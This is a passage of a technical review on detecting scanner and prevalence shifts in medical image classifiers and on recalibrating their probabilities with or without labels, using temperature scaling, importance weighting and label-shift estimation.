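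The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes unsupervised prediction alignment, which adjusts a model's outputs on new data until their distribution matches a reference distribution. Its developers designed it to correct for acquisition shift, but the size of the adjustment can also serve as a measure of prevalence shift. Each use requires the other kind of shift to be absent.

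The mammography researchers combine the output test with the kernel test to try to separate the causes. If either test finds a difference, they estimate the disease rate in the new sample from the model's probabilities and resample the reference images to match it. If the embeddings then no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If the embeddings still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the researchers take an output difference that disappears after resampling as evidence that prevalence has changed too.

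With 500 chest or retinal images, or 250 mammography examinations, the procedure correctly identified 89% of pure acquisition shifts on average. With about 1,000 images, when both the scanners and the disease rate changed, it identified both causes in 77% of trials on chest X-rays and 79% on mammograms.

These results are good for a method without labels, but its estimate of the disease rate assumes that images within each class look the same as before, which is false when the scanner has changed. In the pneumonia example, the estimate could be far too high, and the method could then report a change in the disease rate that never happened. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population with the same disease rate. Its developers suggest adding records such as patient age and scanner type.

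Unlabelled paired scans avoid the problem because the patients and diseases are the same on both devices. They can also provide evidence about calibration. If the model is calibrated on the old scanner and its average probability is 10 percentage points higher on the new one, the new probabilities are about 10 points too high on average. This comparison misses errors that cancel out in the average, such as probabilities that are too extreme in both directions.

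### Why a detected shift may be harmless

Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, compared the size of a shift with how much it worsened detection. He trained networks to find dividing cells, or mitoses, which pathologists count when they grade a tumour. The images came from 200 breast tumours at one Dutch hospital, with 50 tumours imaged on each of four scanners. Experts had marked the mitoses in the images from three of the scanners.

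Aubreville measured the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most mitoses with few false alarms. The average F1 was 0.683 on the scanner used for training and 0.325 on other scanners, according to the paper's abstract. The six cross-scanner results in the paper average 0.36, still about half the score on the training scanner. Each scanner recorded different tumours, so the change of scanner may not explain the whole drop.

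He then trained a second network to identify the scanner from the last layer of the mitosis detector. He used that network's average error, $\varepsilon$, to compute a standard measure of the distance between domains, $1-2\varepsilon$. If the network gives only definite answers, this measure equals $2a-1$, the lower bound on total variation. The average distance was 0.82, so the scanners were easy to tell apart, but the correlation between distance and F1 was only 0.039.

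The smallest distance in the study, 0.57, came with an F1 of 0.19. A detector trained on an older public collection reached an F1 of 0.61 on another scanner despite a distance of 0.91. The study had only nine combinations of training and test data, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but enough to show that a small distance doesn't guarantee good performance. The blood-cell study compared networks and likewise found almost no relation between how easily the collection could be identified from a network's embeddings and how much the network's performance fell on new collections.

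A model's accuracy cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two devices' joint distributions of images and labels. The classifier test gives only a lower bound on that distance, and it uses only the images. The shift can therefore harm the model even when the test's value is small, and a large value allows for harm but does not prove it.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated the difference with a shift that was harmless by construction. They used two chest X-ray networks, each of which computes its 18 outputs from an embedding of 1,024 numbers. If $W$ is the matrix of weights in the last layer and a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

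$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$$

and every output stays the same. There were 1,013 independent directions of this kind. The researchers moved the embeddings of 2,000 images along one of them by three different distances in each network. A kernel test on the embeddings detected all six changes, although no probability had changed except for rounding error. A kernel test on five of the logits detected none.

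The embedding test could also miss harmful changes. In two more networks, the researchers added a fixed number to each of the five logits, as a scanner offset might. The two larger offsets made the Brier score worse, and the logit test detected them in both networks. The embedding test detected none of the offsets.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, noise, blur and resolution. With 200 images from each group, the embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of network and alteration, and the logit test in 52%. The ECE improved in 22 of the 60. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, as Koch and colleagues recommend, but not to withdraw a model or change its temperature.

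Among nine signals that needed no labels, the change in the average predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score and ECE would worsen, but a poor guide to losses in AUC. However, the simulated changes did not alter the disease rate. Moving to another site often does, and the average probabilities would then change even if the model stayed calibrated. The two main networks also had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance.

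### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate the damage itself. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, point out that this is impossible without some assumption about the shift. For example, suppose that all the pneumonia model's readings are 1 higher than before. If the scanner added 1 to each, the model's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.74. If instead the new patients really have cloudier lungs and every reading still means what it used to, the accuracy rises to 0.86. The unlabelled readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which accuracy is correct.

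*Average confidence* estimates a model's accuracy as its mean confidence. This is correct if the model is calibrated on the new device, which is what the tester needs to find out. At the second hospital in the opening example, it would estimate an accuracy of 95%, when the true figure is 80%. A related method, difference of confidence, estimates the change in accuracy from the change in mean confidence. It would also fail there, because mean confidence stayed at 95%.

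*Average thresholded confidence* estimates accuracy on the new device without requiring calibrated probabilities. Using labelled source cases, the tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the accuracy. If 84% of the source answers are correct, 84% of the confidences lie above the threshold. The share of new-device cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. The method assumes that this share still matches the true accuracy, but a scanner that scales up the logits pushes more cases above the threshold without making more answers correct.

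The next table applies both methods to the one-feature model:

| New device | True accuracy | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Adds 1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Multiplies by 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Multiplies by 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Adds noise of variance 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Both methods indicate a slight improvement in accuracy for the two scanners that reduce it. They also indicate a serious loss for the scanner that halves every reading, although no such loss has occurred.

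Białek and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation* (PAPE). It begins with the same step as the classifier test, training a classifier to estimate the probability $h(x)$ that a case $x$ comes from the new data. Each labelled source case then receives the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and new cases. Source cases that resemble the new data count for more. PAPE uses these weighted cases to fit a function that recalibrates the model's probabilities, applies the function to the new cases and estimates the accuracy from the results. An answer with a recalibrated probability of 0.8 of being correct counts as 0.8 of a correct answer. The same sums give estimates of true and false positives, and so of measures such as F1.

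The error in the estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error that remains after this step. Under covariate shift, with accurate weights and enough cases, that error can be small. In tests on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model, PAPE gave better estimates than the other methods. The data were tables rather than images. Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, which sells software for monitoring models.

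An acquisition shift breaks PAPE's central assumption, that each input keeps the same label probability. The pneumonia model is calibrated at every reading on the source device, so it stays calibrated however PAPE weights the source cases. PAPE's estimates therefore equal the average confidences in the table, including 0.86 for the scanner that adds 1. Estimating the ECE from the gap between the original and recalibrated probabilities would give zero for all four altered scanners, although the true values range from 0.08 to 0.12.

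The weights can also fail if a classifier can identify the device almost perfectly, because nearly every source case then gets a weight close to zero. With equal numbers of cases, a source image with $h(x)=0.001$ has a weight of about 0.001, while an ambiguous one with $h(x)=0.5$ has a weight of 1 and counts about a thousand times as much. The estimate may then depend on a handful of unusual source images. The same problem arises when reweighting is used for correction.

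Covariate shift is a common assumption in this field. *DAPPER* (2021) makes it for models that use sensor data from mobile devices, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) does the same for images. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to change together. This is less restrictive, but a new scanner usually changes most of the pixels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses population changes that occur together with data-quality faults, and notes that most earlier work made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

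A different approach compares the answers of several models. One version assumes that a model's accuracy changes in proportion to its agreement with the other models. If its accuracy on the source device was 0.95 and agreement falls from 0.94 there to 0.85 on the new device, its estimated accuracy on the new device is 0.95 × 0.85 / 0.94, or about 0.86. This works if the models disagree more as they become less accurate. If a new stain or camera makes them all mistake lymphocytes for neutrophils, they will still agree while their accuracy falls.

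### Choosing an encoder without labels

A laboratory may only need to know which of several pretrained networks, or *encoders*, will work best on its new microscope. Sharma and Tapadiva used their 15 blood-cell networks to test whether the best encoder could be chosen from unlabelled images. They measured each selection method's *regret*, which is the macro-F1 of the best encoder minus that of the selected encoder.

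The most promising signal was the entropy of the average output. If $\bar p_k$ is the mean probability that the classifier gives to cell type $k$ over all the new images, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k$$

The entropy of the predicted classes is highest when the classifier predicts all the cell types equally often and low when it puts most cells in one class, which is how several encoders failed. With equal numbers of the five cell types, choosing the encoder with the highest entropy gave an average regret of 0.000, compared with 0.235 for choosing by accuracy on the source data and 0.287 for choosing by average confidence.

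Real blood does not contain equal numbers of each cell type. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore resampled the MLL23 collection to imitate more realistic mixes:

| Mix of cells | Regret, highest entropy | Regret, highest source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to circulating blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

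Entropy fails here because a good encoder should no longer predict the classes equally often. If a sample contains 60% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes, and 6%, 3% and 1% of the other types, perfect predictions have an entropy of 0.99, well below the maximum of 1.61. An encoder that wrongly spreads the neutrophils over the other classes scores higher. Increasing the sample from 8 to 400 cells did not help, and the regret remained high.

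Methods based on agreement between encoders had a regret of 0.051 on the balanced cells, but Sharma and Tapadiva did not test them on the realistic mixes. They do not recommend any label-free method for choosing an encoder, and instead advise laboratories to compare encoders on labelled images from representative equipment.

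## Recalibrating with a small labelled sample

The labelled images that reveal a calibration error on a new device can also help correct it. Recalibration leaves the network unchanged and fits a simple function that turns its outputs into better probabilities. Temperature scaling, the simplest choice, fits only one number.

### Fitting a temperature

The laboratory runs the model on its labelled images, computes the NLL of the corrected probabilities at different temperatures, and keeps the temperature with the lowest NLL. With two classes, let $\ell_i$ be the log-odds that the model gives to its predicted class on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The NLL is lowest where

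$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\bigl(c_i-\sigma(\ell_i/T)\bigr)=0$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the outcome and the corrected confidence. The fit balances these gaps across the sample and gives more weight to images on which the model was confident.

For the 200 images from the new scanner, treated as a two-class problem, the solution is a temperature of about 2.0. The NLL falls from 0.646 to 0.570, and the ECE from 0.105 to 0.027:

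| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence at $T=2.0$ | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The images on which the model is most confident account for most of the sum, so the fit corrects its confidence on them almost completely. But the fit makes the model slightly underconfident on the others, including the 40 images on which its confidence was already right.

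If a commercial product shows probabilities but not logits, the laboratory can still apply a temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by $T$. At $T=2$, for example, 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.975 and 0.224, which rescale to 0.81 and 0.19.

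Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the NLL has a single minimum if the sample contains at least one wrong prediction. If every prediction is correct, the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the recalibrated model assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. A small sample can easily contain no errors. For example, a model with 95% accuracy makes no mistakes in 44% of samples of 16 images. They suggest either smoothing the fit slightly or ruling out temperatures below 1. The second remedy would prevent the laboratory from correcting a model that the new device has made underconfident.

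Even with 200 images, the 95% interval for the temperature in the example runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, so an original confidence of 95% could need correcting to anywhere between 73% and 87%. With 32 such images, the interval would run from roughly 1.1 to 9.

The ECE of 0.027 is also too optimistic, because the laboratory chose the temperature to suit these same images. Even a perfectly calibrated model with the corrected confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.043 on 200 new images by chance. The laboratory needs to check the correction on cases it did not use for the fit. With a small sample, it can divide the patients into five parts, fit the temperature on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. It can then fit the final temperature on all the cases.

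The sample must not include images from the network's training set. The scikit-learn software library's guide, *Probability calibration*, explains that a model does better on its training data than on new data, so a correction fitted to the training data leaves the probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

### What each correction can repair

A temperature can correct a change of scale or evenly spread noise, but correcting an offset also requires a bias term. *Platt scaling* fits both a scale $a$ and a bias $b$ for a two-class model, replacing the log-odds $z$ of disease with $az+b$. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia for 50 of the 100 images with 95% confidence and is right about 70% of them, and predicts no pneumonia for the other 50 and is right about 90% of them. A temperature would set the confidence of both groups to about 80%. Platt scaling with $a=0.52$ and $b=-0.68$ sets them to 70%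 and 90%.

The bias term also changes some predictions. In this example, it switches the prediction to "no pneumonia" for every image originally given a probability of pneumonia between 50% and 79%. Such changes can restore accuracy if the bias is estimated correctly, but can reduce it otherwise. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes a prediction.

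With more than two classes, the laboratory can combine one temperature with a bias for each class. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own scale as well as its own bias. *Matrix scaling* lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function constrained only to never decrease. The laboratory can also refit the network's last layer on embeddings from the new device.

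| Correction | Numbers to fit with 5 classes | What it can correct | Labelled cases, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | Scale, evenly spread noise | Dozens |
| Temperature and biases | 6 | Also an offset | One or two hundred |
| Vector scaling | 10 | Also a different scale for each class | A few hundred |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Any distortion that keeps the order of the scores | 1,000 |
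| Refitted last layer | 3,845 | Changes in how useful each feature is | Many hundreds or more |

The count for the last layer assumes an embedding of 768 numbers. The figure for isotonic regression comes from scikit-learn, which recommends Platt scaling for smaller samples. The blood-cell experiment below supports the figure for temperature. The other label counts are rough judgements based on how many numbers each method has to fit.

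The 200-image example shows why isotonic regression needs so many cases. Accuracy rises with confidence across the three groups, so the method would set each group's confidence to its observed accuracy. The ECE on these images would then be zero, even if the observed accuracies were partly due to chance. Isotonic regression also gives the same probability to cases that originally had different ones, which can change the AUC.

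Guo and colleagues compared most of these methods on photographs, without any change of device. On the 110-layer network, vector scaling matched the 1.3% ECE achieved with a temperature, isotonic regression left an ECE of 5.0%, and matrix scaling raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%. Matrix scaling overfitted because, with 100 classes, it had 10,100 numbers to fit on 5,000 images. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) argues that a penalty on unnecessary complexity controls this overfitting, and reports substantial gains over the usual versions of these methods. Vector scaling had little chance to beat a temperature in Guo and colleagues' comparison, because the fitting and test images came from the same source and there was no new offset to correct.

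A study of brain scans provides some evidence on how many parameters to fit at a new site, although for a different kind of model. Sharma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression*, modelled the normal range of cortical thickness in 21,351 healthy people from 216 sites, then adapted the model to six new sites. Before adaptation, the model overestimated thickness at every new site, but its predicted spread was nearly right. An offset would produce this pattern, although the new sites differed in population as well as scanner.

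With 20 healthy people from a new site, adjusting only the centre of the distribution improved the model's log-score, a measure similar to NLL, by a median of 6.0%, while adjusting all four parameters improved it by 3.6%. With 100 people, the gains were 7.3% and 7.8%. Adjusting the model on the smallest samples could make it worse than leaving it unadjusted. If classifiers behave similarly, a laboratory with few labels should fit only the correction it most expects to need. On an MRI scanner, that may well be a bias rather than a temperature.

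### How far a few labels go

In their blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva fitted a temperature on $K$ labelled images for each of the 15 networks and three new collections, then applied it to the rest. The table gives the average ECE for each $K$ and the improvement as a share of what was possible with all the labels.

| Temperature fitted on | Mean ECE | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
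| No correction | 0.351 | 0% |
| Source images | 0.308 | 16% |
| 4 new images | 0.165 | 67% |
| 8 new images | 0.124 | 82% |
| 16 new images | 0.100 | 91% |
| 32 new images | 0.088 | 95% |
| 64 new images | 0.081 | 97% |
| All new images | 0.074 | 100% |

Four labelled images from the new equipment were far more useful than thousands from the old. This is encouraging for laboratories where an expert can label a few dozen cells in an afternoon, but there are reasons to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere.

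The classifiers were extremely overconfident before correction, so even a rough estimate of the temperature brought a large improvement. They also made many mistakes on the new collections, so a small sample usually contained some. A more accurate model might make no mistakes on 16 images, and the fit would then fail. The figures are averages over many networks and collections, but a laboratory has only one sample, which may give a worse result than the average. Cells from the same patient may also appear in both the fitting sample and the test images.

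The remaining ECE of 0.074 is about 18 times the value on the source collection, and labelling more images cannot reduce it if the only correction is a temperature. Bias terms might remove some of it, since the main shift that Sharma and Tapadiva measured acts like an offset, but they did not test this.

Recalibration does not improve accuracy. The version of DinoBloom that recognised only 16% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 would still miss the other 84%. Its confidence would be lower, so a technician would have to check many more cells by hand.

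### How the sample goes wrong

Even a large sample can give the wrong correction if its cases are easier than those in routine use or its mix of classes is different. If a laboratory labels mostly clear-cut cases because they are quick to read, the model will be right more often on them than in routine use, and the fitted temperature will be too low. A classifier that recognises neutrophils well but mistakes lymphocytes for neutrophils will appear well calibrated on a sample of mostly neutrophils.

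Several images from the same patient are usually less informative than the same number from different patients. Suppose the laboratory has 200 images, ten from each of 20 patients, and the model's errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.3. The sample is about as informative as $200/(1+9\times0.3)\approx54$ independent images. The laboratory should also split the images by patient when dividing them between fitting and testing, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did with hospital records.

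A correction fitted on cases from several years ago may be out of date, so recent cases are a better choice. At two German hospitals, the calibration of models for sepsis and delirium shifted over the years, while the AUC showed no significant change. These models used patient records, not images, so a new scanner did not cause the drift.

Recalibration fits the model to the labeller's judgements, including any errors. If a single reader mislabels one case in ten at random, predictions with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% will appear correct only 86% of the time, and the fit will wrongly lower that confidence. A reader who consistently overdiagnoses disease will instead produce a false bias term. For *Multicenter automatic detection of invasive carcinoma on breast whole slide images*, Peyret, Pozin and colleagues (2023) had 25 pathologists mark regions on breast slides and an expert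 check every region. If the expert disagreed, the slide went back for revision until they reached a consensus.

Pooling devices can also produce a correction that suits none of them. At a reported confidence of 80%, the model was 90% accurate on one of the two scanners and 70% accurate on the other. A temperature fitted on equal numbers of images from both would be 1, which changes nothing, while separate fits would give 0.63 and 1.64. Each device therefore needs its own labelled sample, and the software must know which device produced each image.

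### Correcting for a known disease rate

If the laboratory has added extra diseased cases to its sample and fits a bias term on it, the corrected probabilities will match the disease rate in the sample and not the one in the clinic. As long as both rates are known, the laboratory can convert a probability $r$ from the sample's rate $\pi$ to the clinic's rate $\pi^*$:

$$r^*=\frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r+\dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

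If half of the sample has tumours but only 10% of the clinic's patients do, correcting for the difference changes a probability of 80% to 31%. With more than two classes, the same correction adds $\log(\pi^*_k/\pi_k)$ to the recalibrated logit of each class $k$, where $\pi^*_k$ is the class's share of the clinic's patients and $\pi_k$ is its share of the sample.

Alternatively, the laboratory can include the disease rate in the fit. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* multiplies each case's contribution to the NLL by $\pi^*_k/\pi_k$, where $k$ is the case's true class, and fits a temperature and a bias for each class. The paper tests this on 30 medical image tasks, with the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest at deployment. The weighted fit kept the calibration error close to zero, which temperature scaling alone did not. In the two-class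 tasks, the weighted fit reduced wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration.

These tests assumed that images within each class looked the same before and after deployment, which is false when the scanner changes. The researchers fitted the correction on old labelled data and needed only an estimate of the new disease rate. A laboratory with a new scanner can use the same weights, but should apply them to labelled images from that scanner. It then needs only the weaker assumption that the tumours and the healthy cases in its sample are each typical of those the clinic will see.

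The estimated disease rate must also be reasonably accurate. If the clinic's true rate were 5% instead of 10%, the correct probability in the example would be 17%, not 31%. The calibration in the 30 tasks held up when the researchers changed the rates slightly.

Fitting each device separately can introduce a subtler error if the devices' samples have different disease rates. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) studied the same problem with chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They trained networks on X-rays in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The networks learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. On test images where relying on the drain gave the wrong answer, one network had an AUC of only 0.23.

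Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the network's predictions separately for images with and without drains, weighting the cases so that both groups had the same disease rate. The AUC rose to 0.73 on the misleading images. On images where the drain pointed to the right answer, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the network no longer benefited from the shortcut. Each dataset had only 100 test images, and the experiment did not involve different scanners.

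A hospital could face the same situation if most of the pneumonia cases in its labelled sample came from the emergency scanner. If the emergency department sees more pneumonia and will continue to, the probabilities should reflect that. But if the difference arose only from how the hospital collected the sample, fitting each scanner separately without weights would build a false difference into the probabilities.

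### When to retrain instead

The AUC on the new device helps determine how to use the labels. If it is close to its value on the source device, fitting a temperature and bias terms may be enough. If it has fallen well below what the clinic needs, recalibration can make the probabilities calibrated but not useful, so the labels are better used for retraining.

Sharma and Tapadiva retrained one of their general-purpose networks on labelled cells from one of the new collections, then trained a fresh classifier on source images alone. Macro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on that collection and fell by less than 0.01 on the source. It also rose from 0.61 to 0.76 on MLL23, which they had not used in the retraining. Temperature scaling could not have changed these scores, because it leaves the predicted classes the same.

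Peyret and colleagues trained a breast cancer detector on slides from a hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner, then retrained it for a hospital with a 3DHistech scanner. They call this second step "calibration", although it changed the whole network. The original training used 952 slides from 148 patients, and the retraining used 72 slides from 18. Accuracy on small image patches rose from 0.51 to 0.96 at the new hospital but fell from 0.92 to 0.75 at the old one. A hospital that keeps both scanners may therefore need two versions of the model.

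The gain at the new hospital is less certain than it looks. About 92% of the test patches there contained no cancer, so a model that always predicted "no cancer" would have been about 92% accurate. Only four of the 14 test patients had invasive cancer. The comparison also left out the original network with a new bias term, so it does not show how much of the loss only retraining could fix. Staining and slide preparation may also have differed between the hospitals.

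Refitting only the last layer is a less demanding alternative, but it does not always beat recalibration. In the chest-drain experiment, Kina and Petersen combined the AUCs on the misleading and helpful images into a single score, which was 0.56 after refitting the last layer on a small balanced set and 0.73 after separate recalibration. A third option is to correct the embeddings before they reach the classifier. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control tissue on a single slide to estimate how a new scanner has shifted them.

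A retrained model has new logits, so the old temperature no longer applies. The laboratory must recalibrate the model on cases kept out of the retraining, then test it on a third set used for neither step. Retraining cannot recover information that the new device does not record, however many labelled images the hospital collects.

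## Correcting confidence without labels from the new device

A hospital without labels from its new scanner can still adjust the model's probabilities, but it has to rely on an assumption about what has changed. If the assumption is wrong, the correction can do more harm than leaving the model alone. The one-feature pneumonia model is a useful test for each method because its correct probabilities follow from a formula. If a scanner adds 1 to every reading, for example, a good method should subtract 2 from the log-odds.

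### Weighting the source cases

*Importance weighting* reuses the labelled source cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the new data. It assumes covariate shift. Under that assumption, *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows that the calibration loss on the new data equals the loss on the source data after multiplying each case by the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{P_t(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

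where $P_s$ is the distribution of inputs on the source device and $P_t$ the distribution on the new one. In practice, the laboratory estimates the weights with a classifier, as PAPE does, and fits a temperature on the weighted source cases. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) describes this procedure for two published methods, CPCS and TransCal.

Suppose a mammography model reports 90% confidence on every image, but is right on 90% of images of fatty breasts and 75% of images of dense ones. At the source hospital, 20% of the images show dense breasts, so the model's accuracy is 87% and the fitted temperature is 1.16. At a new clinic with the same scanner, 70% of the images show dense breasts. Reweighting the source images to match the clinic's mix gives each dense-breast image a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each fatty-breast image a weight of 0.3/0.8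 = 0.375. The weighted accuracy is 79.5%, which equals the model's true accuracy at the clinic, and the fitted temperature rises to 1.62.

This works because the source data contain plenty of dense breasts. With a new scanner, a few source images may get nearly all the weight, as they can in PAPE. The *effective sample size* shows how many unweighted cases would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ source cases it is roughly

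$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{E_s[w(x)^2]}$$

If a feature is normally distributed with variance 1 on both devices and the new device shifts its mean by $d$, this equals $n\,e^{-d^2}$. The best possible classifier would then identify the device with accuracy $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Shift of the mean, $d$ | Best accuracy at identifying the device | Effective size of 1,000 source images |
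|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 779 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 368 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.93 | less than 1 |

Many small shifts have the same effect as one large shift because their squares add up. If each of 100 independent features moves by 0.3, the total is $100\times0.3^2=9$, which corresponds to the last row. Linear classifiers identified the source of blood-cell images with an accuracy of 0.997, so importance weighting would have very little usable data there. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) combines weighting with temperature scaling and states that its assumption of bounded weights may not always hold. The assumption fails even in the simple example above, where the weight grows without limit as the reading rises.

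Results on real images vary accordingly. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) tested TransCal on several large changes in image type. TransCal lowered the ECE from 0.56 to 0.33 for a large network trained on photographs and tested on sketches, but raised it from 0.62 to 0.64 for a small network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers.

Even perfect weights would not help the pneumonia model after the scanner adds 1 to every reading. As with PAPE, the choice of weights makes no difference, so the fitted temperature stays at 1.

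### Agreement at each confidence level

Dong and colleagues ask whether calibration really requires matching the whole distribution of inputs. If the label probabilities $P(Y=k\mid x)$ are the same on both devices, they prove that each score $s$ corresponds to the same class frequencies on both if and only if, for every class $k$,

$$E_{P_s(x\mid s)}\bigl[P(Y=k\mid x)\bigr]=E_{P_t(x\mid s)}\bigl[P(Y=k\mid x)\bigr]$$

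They call this the *expectation consistency condition*. The left side is the average true probability of class $k$ over all source images that receive the score $s$. The right side is the same average for the new device. Since the score depends only on the image, each side equals the share of images with that score that belong to class $k$.

The condition can hold even when the inputs change a great deal. In an example from the paper, the model gives a reading $x$ the probability $1-x^2/4$, while the true probability is $1-|x|/2$. Readings centre on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the new data. The model gives readings of −1 and 1 a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.50 for both. The new data contain more readings of 1 and fewer of −1, but the model is wrong by the same amount as before. Existing errors therefore carry over when the condition holds, so a laboratory needs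 good calibration on the source device first.

To use the condition, Dong and colleagues retrain the network on labelled source images and unlabelled new ones. They add a second output layer to estimate the true label probabilities and train it on the source labels. They then sort the images from both devices into groups of similar confidence and compare the average estimated probabilities within each group. They add the differences to the training loss, weighted by the share of new images in each group. Small training batches would bias this comparison, so they keep running averages for every group.

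In the retrained networks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.56 to 0.13 on the sketches and from 0.62 to 0.22 on the house numbers. Both are still well above the ECE of about 0.01 achieved by calibrating with labels from the new data. Retraining changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. PseudoCal, which fits its correction on artificial images made by blending images from the new data, was almost as good on the sketches, with an ECE of 0.16, but much worse on the house numbers, with an ECE of 0.52.

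None of these experiments changed only the recording equipment, although the conference summary of *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives a hospital with different X-ray equipment as an example of covariate shift. An offset between scanners would break the assumption behind the proof. In the pneumonia model, a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a reading of 1 on both devices, but the true probability is 0.88 on the old scanner and 0.50 on the new one. The second output layer learned only from the old scanner, so it estimates 0.88 for both. The measured difference is therefore zero at every confidence level, and the loss does not correct the model, even though its true ECE is 0.12.

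The outcome is harder to predict in a deep network. Sketches and photographs also share little at the pixel level, yet the loss reduced the error by more than three quarters. It might do the same for some scanners, but a laboratory could not tell from the loss value whether it had worked.

### A change in class frequencies

Label-shift methods assume that only the prevalence of each class has changed. They first estimate the new prevalences from the model's predictions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that the ratio of new to old prevalence can then be used to update the model's probabilities directly or to weight the source cases for retraining.

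Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, finds these ratios by solving a set of linear equations:

$$\sum_{j}\hat C_{ij}\,w_j=\hat\mu_i$$

Here $\hat C_{ij}$ is the share of source cases that belong to class $j$ and that the model assigns to class $i$. On the new device, the model assigns a share $\hat\mu_i$ of cases to class $i$. The unknown $w_j$ is the new frequency of class $j$ divided by the old one. The method then uses these ratios to correct the probabilities, in the same way as for a known disease rate.

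In the pneumonia example, the model is right for 84% of patients in both groups. If it classifies 74% of new patients as sick, the equations are

$$0.42\,w_1+0.08\,w_0=0.74\qquad\qquad 0.08\,w_1+0.42\,w_0=0.26$$

The solution is about $w_1=1.7$ for pneumonia and $w_0=0.3$ for no pneumonia, so the estimated disease rate is 85%. The correction raises the probability of pneumonia at a reading of 1 from 0.88 to 0.98. This is right if the scanner is the same and an outbreak has raised the rate from 50% to 85%. In simulations of this kind, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that correcting with estimated ratios gave almost the same near-perfect calibration as using the true ones.

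The scanner that adds 1 to every reading also leads the model to classify 74% of patients as sick. BBSE then makes the same correction, although the true probability at a reading of 1 is now 0.50. The log-odds should fall by 2, but the method raises them by about 1.7. This correction lowers accuracy from 0.74 to 0.60.

BBSE also did badly on the blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva tested it in 18 scenarios, combining the three new collections with six mixes of cell types, from equal numbers to 80% neutrophils. BBSE lowered the average macro-F1 in all 18, by 0.035 on average. The researchers attribute this partly to BBSE estimating class frequencies from a classifier that was already failing. The measure also matters, because macro-F1 counts all classes equally, and shifting predictions towards the most common class can improve overall accuracy while harming the rare ones. These results don't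 show how BBSE affected calibration, which macro-F1 doesn't measure.

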